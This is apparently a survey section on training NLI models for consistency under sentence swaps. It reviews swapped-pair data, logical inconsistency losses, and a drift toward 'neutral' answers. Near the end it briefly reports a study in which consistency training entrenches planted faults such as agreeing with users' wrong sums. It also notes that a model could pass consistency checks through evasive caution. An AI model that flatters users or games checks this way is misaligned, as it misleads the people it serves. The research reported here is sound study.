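Since 2018, several groups have trained models to respect the symmetry of contradiction, either by adding swapped pairs to the training data or by penalising inconsistent answers. The models' answers become much more symmetric, but accuracy on ordinary NLI pairs hardly changes.

### Training on swapped pairs

Wang and colleagues followed their swap test with a training experiment. They trained InferSent, DGA, ESIM, KIM and ADV on MultiNLI five times each, swapping 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the contradiction and neutral pairs. The swapped pairs kept their labels. They didn't swap entailment pairs, because a swap usually changes the label.

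Wang and colleagues then ran the models on the stress tests that Naik and colleagues published earlier in 2018, which contain opposites, misspellings or irrelevant additions such as *and true is true*. If a model relies on the wording of hypotheses, its results should change when training moves that wording into the premise. They call a model robust if its results don't change.

The deviation measures how much a model's accuracy changes when pairs are swapped. For each share of swapped pairs, the relative change is measured against the model's accuracy with no swapping. The deviation is the sum of the squares of these changes over the four shares, for both the matched and the mismatched data. ESIM's accuracy on the word-overlap test fell from 57.4% with no swapping to 37.7% with every eligible pair swapped. This is a relative drop of 0.34, and its square adds about 0.12 to the sum.

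The table shows some of the largest changes. The accuracies are for matched data, in percent, and the deviations cover both halves:

| Model and test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, word overlap | 57.4 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 0.470 |
| ESIM, misspellings | 57.1 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 0.370 |
| KIM, negation | 51.4 | 47.4 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 38.9 | 0.281 |
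| InferSent, opposites | 22.9 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 0.173 |

The published deviation for ESIM on word overlap seems to be a mistake, since the published accuracies give about 0.55.

A more serious problem is that squaring makes improvements and declines look the same. InferSent improved on opposites at every level of swapping, which raises its deviation. Wang and colleagues found DGA the least affected model overall, and its five deviations have the lowest sum, 0.123 compared with InferSent's 0.183. But 0.173 of InferSent's total comes from its improvement on opposites. On the other four tests, InferSent's deviations add up to 0.010 and DGA's to 0.050.

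As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also be stable without understanding, because a model that always guesses is perfectly stable. DGA scored only 15% on opposites before any swapping, less than half of what guessing among three labels would give. These results therefore only weakly support their conclusion that DGA is powerful at the level of meaning. The evidence for KIM is stronger, since it scored 83% on the same test, but it gets information about opposites from WordNet.

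### Two problems with the swapped training data

ESIM's losses on misspelled words surprised Wang and colleagues, because swapping sentences should have nothing to do with spelling. The way they built the training data may explain the losses. They swapped the sentences in every contradiction and neutral pair but in no entailment pair, so the sentence written by a crowd worker came second only in entailments. A model could then recognise an entailment by its short second sentence. The stress tests keep the normal order, so such a model would label most pairs as entailments, and its accuracy would fall towards a third. ESIM's fell to about 37% on two tests. But InferSent, trained on the same data, lost only about two points on misspelled words, so this explanation is uncertain.

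The swapped data also contain wrong labels. In a reverse entailment, the hypothesis entails the premise but not the other way around, as with the premise *I bought books* and the hypothesis *I bought 5 books*. Swapping such a pair turns it into an entailment, but it keeps the label "neutral". MultiNLI has about 131,000 neutral training pairs. If 12.5% of them are reverse entailments, as in SICK, swapping all the neutral pairs adds about 16,000 wrong labels. Training on these labels teaches the model that leaving out a detail does not produce an entailment, although leaving out details is one of the most common ways to produce one.

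Wang and colleagues also retrained InferSent on swapped data to see whether its sentence vectors became more useful for other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. They called the improvement marginal. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 76.9% to 77.3% at best, and on product reviews from 78.2% to 79.8%. On seven of nine measures, the best result came from swapping 25–75% of the pairs, but three of the five settings fall in that range. If swapping made no difference and the measures were independent, the best result would still fall in that range on seven or more of them about one time in four.

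### Penalising broken rules

Minervini and Riedel wrote down five rules that a model's answers should obey and penalised the model for breaking them, without labelling the swapped pairs. Three of the rules concern swapped pairs (see "Which labels should survive a swap, and why?"). The other two are that every sentence entails itself, and that if a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c.

Before this training, they counted how often three networks broke the first four rules on SNLI's training data. Each percentage is a share of the cases in which the rule applied:

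| Rule | ESIM | DAM | cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a entails a | 1.00% | 0.09% | 23.76% |
| R2: if a contradicts b, b contradicts a | 9.84% | 16.70% | 46.17% |
| R3: if a entails b, b does not contradict a | 3.23% | 5.92% | 12.29% |
| R4: if a is neutral towards b, b does not contradict a | 10.08% | 16.32% | 18.91% |
| R5: if a entails b and b entails c, a entails c | – | – | – |

R4 is the weaker, correct rule for neutral pairs, which lets a reverse entailment become an entailment after the swap.

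To train a network to obey a rule, Minervini and Riedel needed to measure how badly it broke the rule, not only whether it did. For the symmetry of contradiction, they used this inconsistency loss:

[p(con | s₁, s₂) − p(con | s₂, s₁)]₊

Here p(con | s₁, s₂) is the probability the network gives "contradiction" when s₁ is the premise, and the plus sign means that negative results count as zero. If the network gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.35 in the other, the loss is 0.55. If it gives 0.90 in both orders, the loss is zero. When a rule has two conditions, as R5 does, the smaller of their probabilities replaces the first term.

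A search program then looked for sentences that made the loss as large as possible by changing a word or by removing or inserting a phrase. A language model screened out implausible sentences. For example, DAM's loss on the pair *A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed* and *a man is pushing something* rose from 0.01 to 0.92 when the second *pushing* was replaced with *carrying*. Training alternated between finding such sentences and adjusting the network to reduce both its inconsistency loss and its errors on labelled pairs.

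### Better answers on selected pairs

Networks trained this way, which Minervini and Riedel call regularised, broke the rules much less often. But on SNLI's ordinary test pairs, ESIM's accuracy rose only from 87.25% to 87.55%, a gain of about 30 pairs out of 9,824. DAM gained less, from 86.29% to 86.43%. The largest gain was cBiLSTM's on MultiNLI, from 63.95% to 66.68%.

The improvement was much larger on pairs chosen to expose inconsistency. Minervini and Riedel took the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a network was most inconsistent, included each in both orders and labelled the swapped versions by hand. On the set selected with DAM, DAM's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 83.3%.

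Accuracy started low because of how the pairs were selected. A network's answers to the two orders of these pairs can't both be right, so its accuracy on them can't exceed 50%. But the selection doesn't explain the rise. If training had only made the answers agree, regardless of which was right, accuracy should have stayed at about half or lower. Instead, the regularised DAM mostly settled on the right answer.

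Part of the gain may still come from testing DAM on its own worst cases, since any change to the network could have fixed some of them. Pairs selected with another network make a fairer test:

| Network tested | Pairs selected with | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | DAM | 47.4% | 83.3% | 35.9 points |
| DAM | ESIM | 55.7% | 71.4% | 15.6 points |
| ESIM | ESIM | 52.1% | 78.1% | 26.0 points |
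| ESIM | DAM | 72.4% | 89.1% | 16.7 points |

The gains are still large on the other network's pairs, at about 16 points. So training on the rules made some answers more accurate, but Minervini and Riedel had selected the pairs using four of the same rules. ADV, the version of Minervini and Riedel's method in Wang and colleagues' swap test, still lost 10.5 points on contradictions.

### From a logical rule to a loss

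In 2019, Li and colleagues developed a general way to turn logical rules into losses. They replace "true" and "false" with the model's probabilities, and logical connectives with arithmetic. "A and B" becomes the product of the two probabilities. "If A, then B" becomes the probability of B divided by the probability of A, or 1 if B is at least as probable as A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result, so it is zero when the probabilities fully satisfy the rule.

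An ordinary training label fits this scheme as the rule "this pair has this label". It gives the negative logarithm of the label's probability, which is the standard loss for training classifiers. For the rule that P contradicts H if and only if H contradicts P, the result is

|log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|

where c is the probability of contradiction. This loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while Minervini and Riedel's depends on their difference:

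| Probability of contradiction in the two orders | Difference loss | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most. A model can satisfy the rule by recognising contradictions in both orders or by never predicting them. Neither loss favours the first solution, which is better, so only the labelled pairs push the model towards it.

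Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, then fine-tuned it again with the new losses. They added swapped versions of the labelled pairs, 100,000 unlabelled pairs of captions, and 100,000 unlabelled triples of captions for rules about three sentences. As a control, they also fine-tuned BERT twice without the losses. The last two columns give the global and conditional violation rates for contradictions that the model saw in only one order:

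| Training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | One-sided, of all pairs | One-sided, of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, fine-tuned twice | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% |
| With swapped pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| With unlabelled pairs as well | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4% | 26.8% |
| With triples as well | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% |
| All losses, but only 1% of the labels | 80.6% | 71.1% | 7.8% | 34.0% |

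Consistency improved greatly while accuracy stayed within half a point. In the last row, a model trained on 1% of the labels was far more consistent than the control, which was trained on all of them, but about ten points less accurate on SNLI.

### Consistency by answering "neutral"

Part of the improvement came from predicting fewer contradictions. These are the answers on the 100,000 caption pairs from one training run:

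| Answers in the two orders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in only one | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Neutral in both | 39,231 | 73,425 |

The trained model was also more consistent when it did predict a contradiction, but it predicted one for fewer pairs. If it had still called 26,803 pairs a contradiction in at least one order, as it did before training, its new rate of one-sided answers would have produced about 6,500 violations instead of 1,302.

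Li and colleagues expected the shift toward neutral answers, because they had paired captions at random within a topic. Pairs of captions from different photos are usually neutral, so the shift may have made the model more accurate. But nobody labelled these pairs, and many could be contradictions under SNLI's assumption that both captions describe the same photo. Li and colleagues also warn that, without any labelled data, the losses can push every answer to "neutral".

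The rules about three sentences show the same effect more clearly. One says that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Li and colleagues give an example that an older model got wrong: *John is on a train to Berlin*, *John is traveling to Berlin* and *John is having lunch in Berlin*. The model judged that the first sentence entails the second and the second contradicts the third, but not that the first contradicts the third. BERT made this kind of mistake in about 46% of the triples to which the rule applied, or 49.6% in the run below. The table shows how often it broke each rule when the rule applied:

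| If the model says | it should then say | Broken before | Broken after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z | P entails Z | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z | P contradicts Z | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| P is neutral towards H, H entails Z | P does not contradict Z | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| P is neutral towards H, H contradicts Z | P does not entail Z | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The model improved a good deal on the last two rules, which a "neutral" answer always satisfies. It hardly improved on the other two, which require a definite entailment or contradiction. Violations of the second rule did fall from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, but mainly because the model had learned to avoid situations where the rule applied. These made up about 3.6% of triples before training and only about 0.4% afterwards.

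*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this weakness *implication bias*. With many logical losses, a model can reduce its penalty for breaking "if A, then B" by making A less probable, without learning anything about B. A different loss doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trains large language models with a loss based on the total probability of all the combinations of true and false that a rule allows. "If A, then B" allows both to be false, so a model can still satisfy the rule by judging both false.

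### Swapped pairs with new labels

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, avoided some of Wang and colleagues' wrong labels. They doubled MultiNLI's training data by adding a swapped copy of each pair. Contradictions kept their label automatically, and a group of RoBERTa models assigned labels to the other swapped pairs. In a check of 50 swapped pairs, the new label matched the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time.

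BERT's scores changed as follows:

| Test | Ordinary training | With swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped MultiNLI pairs (contradiction or not) | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Stress tests | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Opposites and similar word relations | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| SNLI pairs with unhelpful hypothesis cues | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| MultiNLI pairs with misleading hypothesis cues | 73.9% | 72.8% |
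| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| Average on four other datasets | 58.0% | 57.6% |

The largest gain was on swapped pairs, the kind of example the model had been trained on. The gain on the stress tests suggests some wider benefit. Liu and colleagues had also hoped that swapping would reduce the model's reliance on cues in the hypothesis, but BERT did slightly worse on both sets designed to test that. Its score on HANS didn't improve either.

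Using a stronger model helped more than training BERT on swapped pairs. After ordinary training, RoBERTa-large scored 88.6% on the swapped pairs and did better than BERT on every other test too. It scored 80.0% on HANS, over 16 points higher than BERT did with or without swapped pairs in its training data.

### Training large language models to be consistent

Recent work on large language models mostly concerns other kinds of consistency, but the same question arises. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two summaries. One version learned from human choices with some errors added, and another learned from the same choices after the researchers had turned them into a consistent ranking and added the comparisons it implied. When the two summaries swapped places, the second version kept the same choice 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the first. Both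 versions agreed with human choices about 70% of the time.

The gain also didn't extend to a different logical relation. When the question changed from which summary was better to which was worse, the model's answers were consistent only about 61% of the time under either kind of training. This rose to 87.9% only after the researchers added negated questions to the training data. Gu and Chen found similarly uneven consistency in GPT-5.4-mini, whose answers stayed the same 98.7% of the time after a change to the passive voice but only 84.6% of the time after a double negation.

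Training for consistency can also strengthen a model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave language models various faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself. One fault was a shortcut much like an annotation artifact, in which a word such as *ambiance* in a restaurant review predicted the rating during training but not in the test. Consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in only half of 173 runs, as expected by chance.

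In another group, the fault was agreeing with users who gave a wrong answer to a sum. The fault became less common in only 25% of 174 runs, although one instruction-tuned model showed almost no change on average. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthen behaviour that is already stable. If they are right, consistency training won't remove a shortcut that gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

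Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that developers should train language models for consistency much more widely. They say it is often easier for people or models to judge whether two answers are consistent than to write the right answer. They recognise that a model might pass such a test by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other, much as BERT moved towards "neutral". They therefore propose combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards useful answers.

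Enforcing consistency can help even without training. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks a model about both a hypothesis and its negation, then asks extra questions to resolve inconsistent answers. This improved both models tested, mainly on questions they had first answered "unknown". The method led to more definite answers, whereas BERT's training had led to fewer. The paper warns that a system can satisfy a logical relation and still get the task wrong.

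### How training changes the test

Training on swapped contradictions makes the swap test less informative, because a model can learn from it that the word *nobody* in either sentence signals a contradiction. A symmetry loss allows the same shortcut, because the shortcut gives the same answer in both orders.

Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, show that a model can reach a perfect symmetry score with little further training. In each pair, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. *Country A borders country B* entails its reverse, while a sentence saying that one thing is part of another contradicts its reverse. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 51.2%, against 50% for guessing. After further training on 48 to 400 examples, depending on the method, it scored 100%.

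The score was still 100% when code numbers replaced the names, so the model hadn't just memorised facts about particular places. But the dataset has only 14 relations, and the model could pass by learning which of them are symmetric. The model's performance on MultiNLI also fell by between 5.8% and 21.5%. Yuan and Vlachos consider the problem far from solved because their sentences have little variety.

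After such training, the useful evidence comes from testing abilities that the training didn't target. If a model was trained only on the symmetry of contradiction, one such test is whether it still recognises one-way entailments and changes its label to neutral when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. The pairs recommended earlier, with unfamiliar opposites or with subject and object exchanged, are still useful too.
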